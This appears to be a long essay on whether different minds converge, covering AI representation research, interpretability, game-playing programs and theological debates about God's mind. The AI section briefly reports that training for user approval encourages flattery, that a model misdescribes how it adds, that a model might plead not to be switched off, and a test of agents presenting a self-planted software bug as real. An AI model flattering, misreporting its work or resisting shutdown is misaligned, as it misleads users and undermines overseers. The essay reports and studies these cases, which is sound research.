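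*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows what an agent must remember even if it only has to do well on average. Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a building with two corridors that end in identical doors. It should turn left at the end of one and right at the end of the other. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it will often turn the wrong way in at least one corridor. These mistakes raise its average loss more when it faces such pairs often and when the right choice in each is clear. An agent whose average loss is small enough must therefore remember which corridor it took.

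Nayebi applies the same reasoning to conditions that last for a while. To hide from a certain noise at dangerous times and investigate the same noise at safe ones, an agent needs a lasting internal state that tracks whether the time is dangerous or safe. Nayebi compares such states to emotions because they influence behaviour across many tasks, but doesn't claim that the agent would feel anything. This gives some mathematical support to the idea that the leaking submarine needs something that functions like fear.

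One of Nayebi's results comes close to proving convergence. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tasks, and their memories contain no distinctions that the tasks don't require, then their memories must match except for the labels, so whenever one agent distinguishes between two past histories, the other does too. Both conditions are demanding, because people remember many things that no task requires, and aliens may have different tasks. As Nayebi observes, no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that don't affect how well it achieves its goals, so Rescher's mole-like beings could still do without a theory of light.

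Agents can also agree on all their predictions and disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the recovery rate for an illness is 50% with a drug and 50% without it. One doctor thinks the drug does nothing. Another thinks it cures everyone who would have stayed ill and stops everyone else from recovering. They predict the same recovery rates with and without the drug, but they disagree about whether it caused a particular patient's recovery. Nayebi shows that even perfect performance on the tests for a world model doesn't settle questions of this kind.

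### Different limits, different methods

None of these theorems determines how an agent computes its answers. Cifuentes mentions two ways of testing whether a large number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test picks smaller numbers at random and uses each to check a condition that every prime satisfies. A number that isn't prime passes each round at most a quarter of the time, so after twenty rounds the chance of a mistake is less than one in a trillion. The AKS test, published in the early 2000s, relies on deeper mathematics and is never wrong, but is much slower in practice. Which test is better depends on how much time we have and how bad a mistake would be.

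In *Understanding Human Intelligence Through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Tom Griffiths traces much of human thought to three limits. People have limited lifetimes, so they need to learn quickly from a few examples. Their computation is limited, because nobody can add neurons to a brain when a problem is hard, so they break problems into parts and decide what is worth thinking about. Their ability to communicate is also limited, so they need language and teaching to build on what earlier generations learned. Another mind might not have all of these limits, or might have them in a different form.

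A program can fit many human lifetimes of practice into a few days. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. A mind with that much practice has less need for strong expectations that would let it learn from a few games.

The best choice also depends on the time available. Suppose a visitor knows a restaurant that she rates at 6 out of 10. She thinks a new one has a one-in-four chance of being a 10 and is otherwise a 2. If she is in town for one night, she should go to the familiar restaurant, since the new one is worth only 4 on average. If she is staying for four nights, she should try the new one first and return to the familiar one if it is bad, because this gives her an average total of 25 instead of 24. A resident with the same beliefs and tastes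 should also explore, so a resident and a one-night visitor can both maximise expected utility and still behave differently.

Differences in computing power affect methods more directly. The simple chess program had to examine 27,000 sequences of moves to find the smothered mate. A person who checked one sequence a second would need seven and a half hours, so learning patterns is worth years of her time. A computer that checks a million a second finishes in about three-hundredths of a second and gains almost nothing from knowing this pattern. Each uses the better method for its own limits, because the best method is the one that gives the best results after accounting for the time and computation it uses. No physical mind has unlimited computation, though. The same computer would need nearly nineteen years to look ten moves ahead instead of three, so it needs shortcuts too, but for harder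 problems than the human does.

The limit on communication may be the easiest for a machine to overcome. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) estimated that speech conveys about 39 bits a second, in languages as different as Japanese and English. At that rate, saying a trillion bits would take about 800 years, while a fast computer network can copy them in under two minutes. A cyclist can't send her sense of balance to a friend, so she has to describe what she does and let him practise. Beings that could copy skills directly might never have invented teaching, and their ideas wouldn't have to be simple enough to put into sentences.

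## What present AI systems show

If limits shape thought, as Griffiths argues, AI systems should think differently from people because their limits are different. But most of them learned from things that people wrote, drew or photographed. When a language model resembles us, it may have found the only good way to solve a problem, or it may just have learned our way from its training data.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

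A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. These lists are the nearest thing it has to concepts, because they determine what it groups together. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks become more capable, they come to group things in the same way, even if some learn only from pictures and others only from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and sentences are both shadows of one world, so networks that learn enough from either should end up with the same model of it.

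Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten pictures that the vision model placed closest to it and the ten captions that the language model placed closest to its caption, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those ten pictures. The average overlap gives a score from 0 to 1. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but no score exceeded about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong or weak agreement. In a sample of 1,024 pictures, two unrelated models would score about 0.01, so the best pairs score far above chance but still share fewer than two of ten neighbours on average.

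"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. It suggests three reasons. Few representations can serve many tasks at once, large networks are more likely to contain the best one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. Simple solutions are scarce, as Minsky argued in his sparseness argument.

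For an idealised world, they can prove agreement. Suppose lighthouses appear in 1% of scenes, cliffs in 2%, and both together in 0.5%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.02% of scenes, so they occur together 25 times as often as chance predicts. For any two things *a* and *b*, the logarithm of this ratio is

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))].

Some common training methods push a network to make the similarity between two inputs equal this number, apart from a constant. If every scene has exactly one picture and one description, and neither loses any information, the numbers are the same for pictures and text. Real pictures and captions lose information. For example, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and what it is like to watch a total eclipse can't be put in a caption. More detailed captions raised the scores, as we would expect from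 the theory.

### Which similarities survive correction

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways large models can look alike by chance. Some measures of similarity give higher scores to longer lists of numbers, even when the numbers are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks therefore have more chances of a lucky match, since two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers to compare, while two with ten layers each have only 100.

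To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that captions and pictures no longer matched, repeated the comparison many times, and found the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. They then rescaled each real score *s* to (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if it was below τ.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its likeness to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models increasingly matched vision models in which items they placed close together, such as a lighthouse and a harbour, but not in how close they placed them.

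*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that correcting a maximum over layers can remove the trend, so models may still be converging on an overall structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. Both sides accept that models agree about neighbours.

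Some of the likeness may come from the way engineers build networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training. Untrained models had a CKA similarity of 0.864, while trained ones had 0.612. Both scores may be too high, because CKA is one of the measures that long lists can inflate. Still, since models that have learned nothing can score high, a high score doesn't prove that two networks have discovered the same facts.

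Perfect agreement between two networks wouldn't tell us what their representations are about, either. Suppose an internal state becomes active for horses and also for cows on dark nights. It may represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it may represent "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of correlation can't solve it.

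### Different ways to add

Networks that group their inputs in similar ways may still reason differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that language models are alike mostly in how they process a question before selecting an answer, and that they are most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. To learn how the models get from that processing to an answer, researchers have to trace particular calculations.

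*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is around 92, and the other determines only the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. But when someone asks the model how it got the answer, its reply describes the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

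Anthropic suggests that the model learned how to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of adding. Anyone who relied on its explanation would have concluded that it adds as people do. A person who "just knows" that 36 and 59 make 95 may also say they carried the 1 when they didn't.

*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) describes a much smaller network that learned to add long numbers by a method closer to the one taught in school. It handles each column of digits separately, as a child does, but works on the columns in parallel instead of moving from right to left. It has trouble with rare sums such as 445 + 555, where the carry from the last column must pass through another column that already adds to 9. A child who carries from right to left has no special difficulty with these sums, so the errors reveal the difference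 in method, as Marr said they would.

An older result shows that networks with the same task and the same kind of training can learn different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied small networks that learned addition modulo 59, in which the count returns to zero after 58. They found two methods, both of which place the numbers around a circle, as on an ordinary clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2.

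The clock method adds angles. The 9 is at 270 degrees and the 5 is at 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock.

In the pizza method, the network finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 9 and 5 the midpoint lies towards 7 o'clock, as it does for 8 and 6. For 11 and 3 it lies towards 1 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 2 on the clock has its midpoint on the line from 1 to 7, which cuts the clock in half like a pizza, so the network can work out the answer from the line. The method fails for 10 and 4 because they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, where all such lines cross. Networks solve this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

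Changing a network's width, or how much it used attention, could switch it between the clock and pizza methods, and some networks ran several methods at once. This is good evidence against the idea that everyone who solves a problem must use the same method. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. That may also be right, because whether two systems share a method depends on how much detail we include when we describe it.

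### Predicting what people choose

A system that predicts people's choices does not necessarily think as they do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model given further training on 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. In one common type of experiment, a player chooses repeatedly between slot machines and sees what each choice pays. The researchers put each experiment into words, and Centaur learned to predict what the person would do next.

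Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it had not been trained on, generally more accurately than the models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Binz and colleagues also found that its internal activity became more like human brain activity after the extra training.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, answer that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". Lebiere, one of the group, helped to propose the standard model of the mind. Their objection has force, because a model can predict behaviour without showing how the mind produces it, just as someone who has taken the same bus for years can predict when it will come without knowing how the company plans its timetable.

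Other models can also predict human choices well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) tested several language models on one decision task. On average, Centaur gave the choices people made only about 3% more probability than Llama Maverick, a general-purpose model, and the difference was not statistically significant. These results don't show whether either model works as people do.

As with addition, it helps to test the system until it fails. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a memory test in which people can usually repeat about seven digits. Centaur repeated as many as 256. A model of human memory should fail at about the same length as people do, but Centaur had only learned from people's choices, and its own memory could always hold more than theirs.

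### A workspace inside language models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked in Anthropic's models for a counterpart of the workspace that global workspace theory proposes in the brain. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in the model's internal activity would, on average over a thousand texts, make it more likely to output that word immediately or later. They could then list the words the model was ready to output at any point in a text, and replace one with another in its internal activity.

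For example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The sentence doesn't mention a spider, but "spider" appeared on the list halfway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 questions of this sort, similar replacements produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

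Many processes can use the same word, as the theory requires. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model answered three different questions with China's capital, language and continent. Over a wider range of questions, though, such replacements worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacements.

Much of what the model does bypasses the list. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" on the list. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. When the researchers suppressed the most active words on the list, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text, but it failed almost every question that required two steps. About 25 words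 were typically active at a time, and they accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the brain's workspace in a machine. Signals in the brain circulate between regions, while in a language model they pass through the layers once for each piece of text. The researchers found no clearly separate specialised processes, and their method can identify only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it may miss part of the workspace. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Anthropic was studying its own models, but it invited outside comment. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response to their questions.

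The model's shared workspace is better evidence of convergence than Centaur's predictions, because nobody trained the model to develop one and its training text contained no record of brain activity to imitate. Such a workspace is useful to any system in which many processes need the same intermediate result. But the model learned from writing in which people reason in words, step by step, and the method looks only for contents that a model could put into words. A mind that had never learned a language might have a workspace this method couldn't detect, or no workspace.

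### Learning without human examples

The human contribution to the data AI systems learn from is hard to remove. Huh and colleagues worked out which colours tend to occur together in photographs and, separately, which colour words tend to occur together in text. Both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive. The two results are not fully independent, because human vision influenced both sources. People wrote the text, and cameras record red, green and blue to suit the three kinds of colour receptor in human eyes. An alien with five kinds might arrange colours differently, and so might a network that learned from the alien's cameras.

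People also choose which systems to build. Huh and colleagues point out that researchers often want AI to reason like a human, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available computer chips. Systems could therefore become more alike even if very different ones would work just as well.

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, so it had no human games to copy. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) searched its network for concepts that human players use and found many of them, including which side has more material. AlphaZero can't have learned these concepts from people, so the game itself probably makes them useful.

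AlphaGo Zero learned Go concepts in a different order from people. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones across the board. The program learned ladders only late in its training, after it had mastered much that beginners find harder. This counts against the view that all minds find the same simple ideas first. AlphaGo Zero's designers also trained a similar network on games by human experts. That network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played much worse.

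In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They searched its network for patterns that fitted its own games better than human ones, and kept those they could teach to another network. Then they showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, together with AlphaZero's choices. All four became better at solving similar positions.

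Deutsch would expect people to be able to learn such concepts. But four players is a small sample, and practice may explain part of their improvement. The researchers had also discarded any concept they couldn't teach to a network, which made success more likely. The experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but it can't show how many they are unable to learn.

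Programs that learn from their own games can also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. KataGo, which learned Go mainly by playing itself, is stronger than any human, but Tony Wang and colleagues (2023) found a way to beat it in more than nine games out of ten. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounds it, and KataGo doesn't respond until the ring can't be saved. A strong amateur learned the method and won without a computer's help. KataGo evidently doesn't evaluate the safety of a group of stones the way a human expert does, though the two may agree about most positions.

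Humans still influenced these programs by inventing the games and designing the networks. The programs are also specialists, which Huh and colleagues exclude from their hypothesis because a narrow task may allow shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of the world. Nobody has built a broadly capable system that learned about the world without any human data, so the self-play programs are the best available test of whether AI systems resemble us only because they learned from human data. They suggest that working on the same problem leads to some of the same concepts, but that much of the method can still differ.

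### Karpathy's ghosts

A program that plays against itself gets its aim from its designers, who reward it for winning. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, sees training as the main reason to expect minds to differ. In *The space of minds* (2025), he compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models.

Natural selection favoured animals that protected themselves, sought power and status, and reproduced. Many also had to deal with allies and rivals. A serious failure at almost any task could kill an animal, so animals needed to be reasonably good at everything. A language model first learns to imitate human text. Its developers then reward it for completing tasks, and they keep the versions that users like best, which encourages flattery. Failure at one task doesn't kill it, so it can be very good at some things and poor at others. In an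 interview that Willison quotes, Karpathy said that developers are building "ghosts or spirits", not animals. He thinks the difference between what evolution and training reward matters more than the difference between brain cells and computer chips, because it determines what each kind of mind eventually becomes.

His argument is stronger for aims than for concepts. A predator and a flatterer have different aims, but both need to tell people from trees. Huh and colleagues expect networks with different training goals to represent the world alike, as long as the goals are broad enough. It would be odd, however, if systems that nobody had selected for survival all feared death for the same reason animals do.

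Training on human writing could also lead language models to act as if they feared being switched off. Karpathy's own caveat is that these models are still rooted in animal intelligence because they digest what humans have made. To predict what a frightened character will say next, a model has to learn how fear affects people's words and plans. If it then pleads with someone not to switch it off, we can't tell from its words alone whether it is continuing a familiar kind of story or has acquired a lasting tendency to avoid being switched off.

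We can also learn by changing a model's training and seeing what else changes. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during various tasks with questions about its principles, such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained it only on its answers. Then, without asking any such question, they gave it 27 records of an AI agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself, and asked for a progress report. The training lowered the model's average score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 for openly admitting the planted bug to 1 for presenting it as real. When they suppressed the words about ethics and reflection that had become more active in the model's workspace, the score rose to 0.22. The training changed what the model did with what it already knew, without teaching it anything about software.

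## What arguments about God assume about his mind

Nobody can experiment on God's mind as researchers do on AI systems, so conclusions about what he would do depend heavily on assumptions about how he thinks. Many arguments treat him as a thinker like us with far more knowledge and power, but some of the most influential theologians rejected this view.

### A mind that sees everything at once

In the *Summa Theologiae*, begun around 1265, Aquinas asked whether God's knowledge is discursive, meaning that it moves step by step from one thing known to another. The Thomistic Institute's *Of God's Knowledge* gives this part of the work in English. Human thought moves in two ways, when we turn from one thing to another and when we work from premises to a conclusion we didn't know before. Aquinas denied that God does either.

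We can take in many things together if we see them in a single thing, as when we see a whole room in a mirror. In Aquinas's view, God sees everything in himself, because he is the cause of everything, so he never has to turn from one thing to the next. He doesn't draw conclusions either, since anyone who does so starts out not knowing the result. Aquinas's God would know that the chemist has shut, and why, without working it out from the closing time and the clock.

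This God has no memories, because all of time is present to him, and he makes no inferences, so he meets neither part of the memory-plus-logic definition. He doesn't even meet the minimal definition of a mind, because he takes in no information. Aquinas compares him to a builder, who knows a house before it exists because he designed it, and us to visitors, who learn about it by looking.

Aquinas thought that no intellect could conceive a contradiction, so God and humans share at least one standard. Their methods have almost nothing in common, and there is little reason to expect their concepts to match. Some thinkers had suggested that God knows individual things through general causes, as an astronomer can predict every eclipse from the movements of the heavens. Aquinas rejected this because God would then know what kind of thing exists but not which one it is. A mind that knows every individual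 directly has no need to save effort by grouping features into objects, so Minsky's economy argument doesn't apply to it. On aims, Aquinas observed that the same knowledge can lead to opposite results and produces a definite one only when combined with a will.

If God's knowing is so unlike ours, it is unclear what "God knows" means. Aquinas took up this problem in the preceding part of the *Summa*. A word used twice can have the same meaning, unrelated meanings (as "bank" does for rivers and money), or different but connected meanings. His example of connected meanings is "healthy", which can describe an animal, a medicine that makes the animal healthy, or urine that is a sign of the animal's health. According to his doctrine of analogy, "knows" has connected meanings for God and for us, because our knowledge comes from God's and imperfectly resembles it.

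To apply a word to God, we keep the perfection it expresses and remove whatever belongs to our limited way of having it. We would remove learning, forgetting and working things out from the meaning of "knows", and keep the idea of being right about how things are. We can then conclude that God makes no mistakes, but this doesn't help us much in guessing what he would do.

### Denials, and a dog in the sky

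The Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides, who died in 1204, thought we cannot describe what God is, even by analogy. In *The Guide of the Perplexed* he argued that "God is living" can mean only that God is not dead, and "God knows" only that he is not ignorant. Maimonides also allowed descriptions of what God does. People can call God merciful because his works resemble those of a merciful person, but this implies nothing about what he feels.

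Maimonides thought that we can get closer to knowing God by learning what he is not. He imagined people who have heard that ships exist but don't know what a ship is. One learns that it is not a mineral, another that it is not an animal, and others that it is not a plant, not flat like a door, not a sphere and not solid all the way through. The last of them nearly knows what a ship is. But these denials help because the people already have some idea of what else a ship could be. We don't know what the alternatives are for God, so we can't tell how much each denial rules out.

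Aquinas objected that on this view we could just as well say "God is a body", meaning only that God is not a mere possibility. People who call God living mean more than that he differs from lifeless things.

Baruch Spinoza went further than Maimonides in his *Ethics* (1677). He argued that if intellect and will belonged to God's essence, they would have no more in common with ours than the constellation called the Dog has with the animal. Our intellect understands things that already exist, while God's would have to come before them as their cause. Aquinas had said much the same about the builder and the visitor without concluding that the two kinds of knowledge share only a name. Spinoza reached that conclusion by adding the premise that an effect differs from its cause in precisely what it receives from the cause. This looks false as a general rule, since a poker that gets its heat from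 a fire is hot like the fire.

Some scholars read the comparison as an attack on theologians who credit God with an intellect, rather than as Spinoza's own account of God's mind. He certainly denied that God acts for a purpose. He wrote in a letter that a triangle, if it could speak, would say that God is eminently triangular. Xenophanes had made a similar point about horses.

### Hume's three speakers

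The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the main positions to three characters in his *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, after his death. Cleanthes argues that the world is like one great machine, made of smaller machines whose parts fit together precisely. He reasons that because humans design machines, and similar effects have similar causes, a mind somewhat like a human's must have designed the world. If the argument works, it proves both that God exists and that his mind resembles ours.

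Philo replies that analogies get weaker as the cases become less alike. If blood circulates in some people, we can be sure that it circulates in others, but those who inferred that sap circulates in plants were wrong. The universe is very unlike a house, and we have never watched anyone make a universe. Thought is also only one of many causes, along with heat and attraction. Philo asks why we should make "this little agitation of the brain" the model of everything. He thinks we do so out of partiality to ourselves, and he sees no good reason to think that even the inhabitants of other planets reason as we do.

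Cleanthes answers with two stories. In the first, a voice from the clouds speaks to every nation at once in its own language and gives wise advice. In the second, books reproduce like animals, and somebody opens one and finds a well-argued case. Cleanthes insists that nobody would doubt that a mind lay behind the voice, or behind the original book from which the others descend, although we have no experience of either. He seems right, but in both stories we recognize a mind by understanding sentences, as Davidson's interpreter does. The eye, which Cleanthes offers as an equally clear case, contains no sentences. Natural selection can also explain the eye without a designer, though Hume wrote too early to know this.

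The third speaker, Demea, is certain that God exists but objects to describing him as similar to us. He says that gratitude, envy and pity suit beings in our situation and help keep us alive. If Griffiths is right that many human methods suit our limits, a God without those limits would not need those methods either. Demea adds that our ideas come from our senses and that our thoughts are always changing. Hume later has him describe God as perfectly simple and unchanging, so that God's mercy and justice are a single act and he never forms a new judgement.

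Cleanthes says that a mind without distinct thoughts that follow one another has no thought, reason, will or love, and so is "no mind at all". He says that people who believe in such a God are atheists without knowing it. Demea has little to say against this, because he had already granted that thought without change would not really be thought. Aquinas could have given a better answer, which is that knowledge doesn't always require steps. For example, a person who glances at three coins knows that there are three without counting. But a glance still begins and ends, and nobody has experienced knowledge that has no beginning or end.

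The dispute is partly about the word "mind". Cleanthes counts something as a mind only if it has one thought after another, so any divine mind must by definition resemble ours in that respect.

Philo, in turn, attacks the human-like God. If the order of the world needs a designer, then the order of the designer's ideas needs a cause too, and we might as well have stopped at the world. Cleanthes replies that we can give the cause of something without knowing what caused that cause. He is right, since a doctor can blame an illness on a virus without knowing where the virus came from. But Philo's complaint is that a plan as detailed as the world leaves just as much order to explain. Aquinas's God escapes this objection because he has no separate ideas to arrange, but Cleanthes would refuse to call him a mind for the same reason.

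According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, the most popular interpretation takes Philo to speak for Hume. But late in the *Dialogues*, Cleanthes warns Demea that if we abandon all human analogy, we abandon all religion.

### What a good God would probably create

Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher, sides with Cleanthes. In *The Existence of God* (1979, revised in 2004) he describes God as a person without a body who exists throughout time, and he uses Bayes's rule to argue that such a person probably exists. He therefore has to estimate how likely a world like ours would be if God existed, which depends on what God would want.

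Swinburne argues that anyone who sees that an action is good has a reason to do it. People ignore such reasons because of desires like greed, or because they are too weak to act. God knows which actions are good and has no such desires or weaknesses, so he always acts well. One good thing he could do is create beings who choose freely between good and evil and can help or hurt one another. Creating them would also be risky, because they might do terrible harm. Swinburne thinks a good God might reasonably create them or not, and puts the chance that he would at about a half. Such beings need bodies and an orderly world in which their actions have predictable results, and we live in a world like that.

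That estimate matters greatly, because the conclusion changes with our view of God's aims. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we start by giving God's existence a probability of 10%, and think that a world like ours would have a 1% chance of existing without him.

| Chance that God would create a world like ours | Probability that God exists, given such a world |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
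| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

Our world is strong evidence for God on the first estimate, no evidence on the second, and evidence against him on the third. Somebody who thinks we can't guess God's aims has no basis for choosing among these estimates. The philosopher Elliott Sober has made this objection to design arguments in general. He argues that we can't say how likely a designer would be to make an eye unless we know something about the designer's goals and abilities.

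Swinburne can reply that his premise covers every rational being, so he isn't relying on God's resemblance to humans. According to Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Swinburne has argued that knowing everything may imply being perfectly good. Danaher has some sympathy with this, because he thinks that if there are moral truths, more intelligent beings are more likely to discover them and act on them. But according to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't bring good aims with it. Yudkowsky's hypothetical mind, which classifies a rescue as "fuzzle" and leaves the toddler on the track, directly challenges Swinburne's premise. Swinburne would have to say that this mind doesn't really understand that the rescue is good. He therefore needs moral truths that motivate anyone who understands them, and many philosophers doubt that there are any.

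Even a perfectly good God might not create people. If he valued beauty more than freedom, he might fill the universe with crystals and create no people. Swinburne puts the probability that God would create people at one half, but this estimate depends on the value of free choice, and we are hardly neutral judges of how valuable beings like us are.

### Reasons we might not see

If we can say what a good God would probably create, we can presumably also say what he would probably not allow. In 1979 William Rowe described a fawn caught in a forest fire, which lies in agony for days before it dies, with nobody there to see it. His argument can be set out in four steps:

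1. No good that we know of would justify letting the fawn suffer.
2. So, probably, no good at all would justify it.
3. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would allow such suffering only for the sake of some greater good that required it.
4. So, probably, there is no such God.

Sceptical theists reject the move from the first step to the second. They believe in God, but hold that our failure to see his reason for permitting an evil is no evidence that he has none. Stephen Wykstra argued in 1984 that not seeing something is evidence of its absence only when we would probably see it if it were there. We can look into a garage and conclude that it contains no elephant, but not that it contains no fleas. Wykstra thought that God's reasons are as easy for us to miss as the fleas, because God's understanding exceeds ours at least as much as a parent's exceeds a month-old baby's.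 Rowe answered that loving parents who let a child undergo a painful operation stay with the child and offer comfort, while many people who suffer do not feel God's comforting presence.

Michael Bergmann's version of the sceptical point, as Danaher summarises it, is that we have no good reason to think the goods and evils we know of, or the connections between them, are a representative sample of all there are. Someone who fishes with a coarse net shouldn't conclude from the catch that the sea has no small fish. Similarly, we may notice only the goods that creatures like us can appreciate.

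Critics say that this scepticism also applies to our own decisions. Suppose a woman sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. If some unknown good might justify God in letting the child drown, her rescue might prevent that good. She can't call this unlikely if she has no idea what goods there are. A sceptical theist can reply that she should act on what she knows, as a doctor prescribes the drug that has done best in trials although it may harm this patient. This is sensible advice, but the doctor assumes that the trials are representative, and Bergmann denies that we can assume this about the goods we know of. The woman could ignore the unknown goods if they were as likely to favour the rescue as to count against it, but sceptical theists say that we can't make that sort of estimate.

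Everyday knowledge faces a similar problem. God might have created the world an hour ago, complete with our memories of earlier years, for a reason beyond our understanding. Sceptical theists can't reply that a good God would not deceive us, because they would then be judging his reasons. Bergmann answers that we know about the past through memory and evidence, without first working out what God would do. If he is right, sceptical theists can still trust their memories. They have more trouble trusting promises that God is supposed to have made, because they would need to know that he had no hidden reason to break them.

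Danaher, who finds the same pattern of reasoning in arguments about AI risk, observes that sceptical theism depends on God knowing vastly more than we do. But it also requires his aims to be like ours, because his hidden reason for allowing evil has to be one that we would accept as good if we understood it. If God's goodness shared only a name with ours, as the constellation called the Dog does with the animal, he might have a reason that we would find appalling, and calling him good would not reassure us. John Stuart Mill made this complaint in 1865, when he refused to call any being good unless it was good in the sense he applied to people.

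Sceptical theism also conflicts with Swinburne's argument. If we can't judge whether God has a reason to let a fawn burn, we can't say that he would probably create free beings either, since he might have an unknown reason not to. A believer who uses the world's order as evidence for God but doesn't count its suffering as evidence against him has to explain why we understand God's reasons in one case but not in the other.

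### Playing games with a superior being

In *Superior Beings* (2007, first published in 1983), the political scientist Steven J. Brams asks how a being who was omniscient, omnipotent, immortal and incomprehensible would act differently from us. He applies game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and shows that knowing more can sometimes be a disadvantage.

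In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The best outcome for each driver is to drive on while the other swerves, and the worst is a crash. In the table, outcomes are ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the superior being's ranking first.

| | Human swerves | Human drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Superior being swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Superior being drives on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

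Suppose that in Chicken the superior being foresees what the human will do, and the human knows this. If she is going to swerve, he will drive on to get 4 rather than 3, and she will get 2. If she is going to drive on, he will swerve to get 2 rather than 1, and she will get 4. So she drives on and he has to swerve. If she didn't know about his foresight, she couldn't take advantage of it. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams counts 78 different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In six of them, including Chicken, the omniscient player does worse than the other player, who gets her best outcome.

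His solution is to let the players change their positions after their first choice, as countries in a dispute can. If both have backed down, each gets 3. If the superior being then turns aggressive to get 4, the human can turn aggressive too, which leaves both with 1. The superior being then does better to back down again, which gives him 2 and the human 4. Since he can foresee all this, he keeps to the compromise.

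*Playing with God*, a review of the book in the magazine Open, objects that game theory is only for people of roughly equal intelligence, which seems too strict. The argument about Chicken assumes that one player predicts perfectly, so it doesn't need the players to be equally clever. It does need the superior being to rank outcomes as a human driver would and always choose the best reply to what he foresees. If he had the same foresight but had resolved never to swerve, and the human knew it, she would swerve and he would get his best outcome. He loses because of how he makes decisions, and a mind that knows everything doesn't have to decide that way. The argument fails completely for Aquinas's God, who doesn't find out what someone will do and then work out a response.

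Brams (1982), in *Belief in God*, applied the same approach to a game about whether God would reveal himself. The superior being's first aim is for the human to believe in him, and his second is to stay hidden. The human's first aim is for the evidence to support whatever she decides, and her second is to believe. Whether or not she believes, he does better by staying hidden. She can work this out, so she doesn't believe. Both would have preferred him to reveal himself and her to believe, as Futility Closet's *The Revelation Game* (2016) points out.

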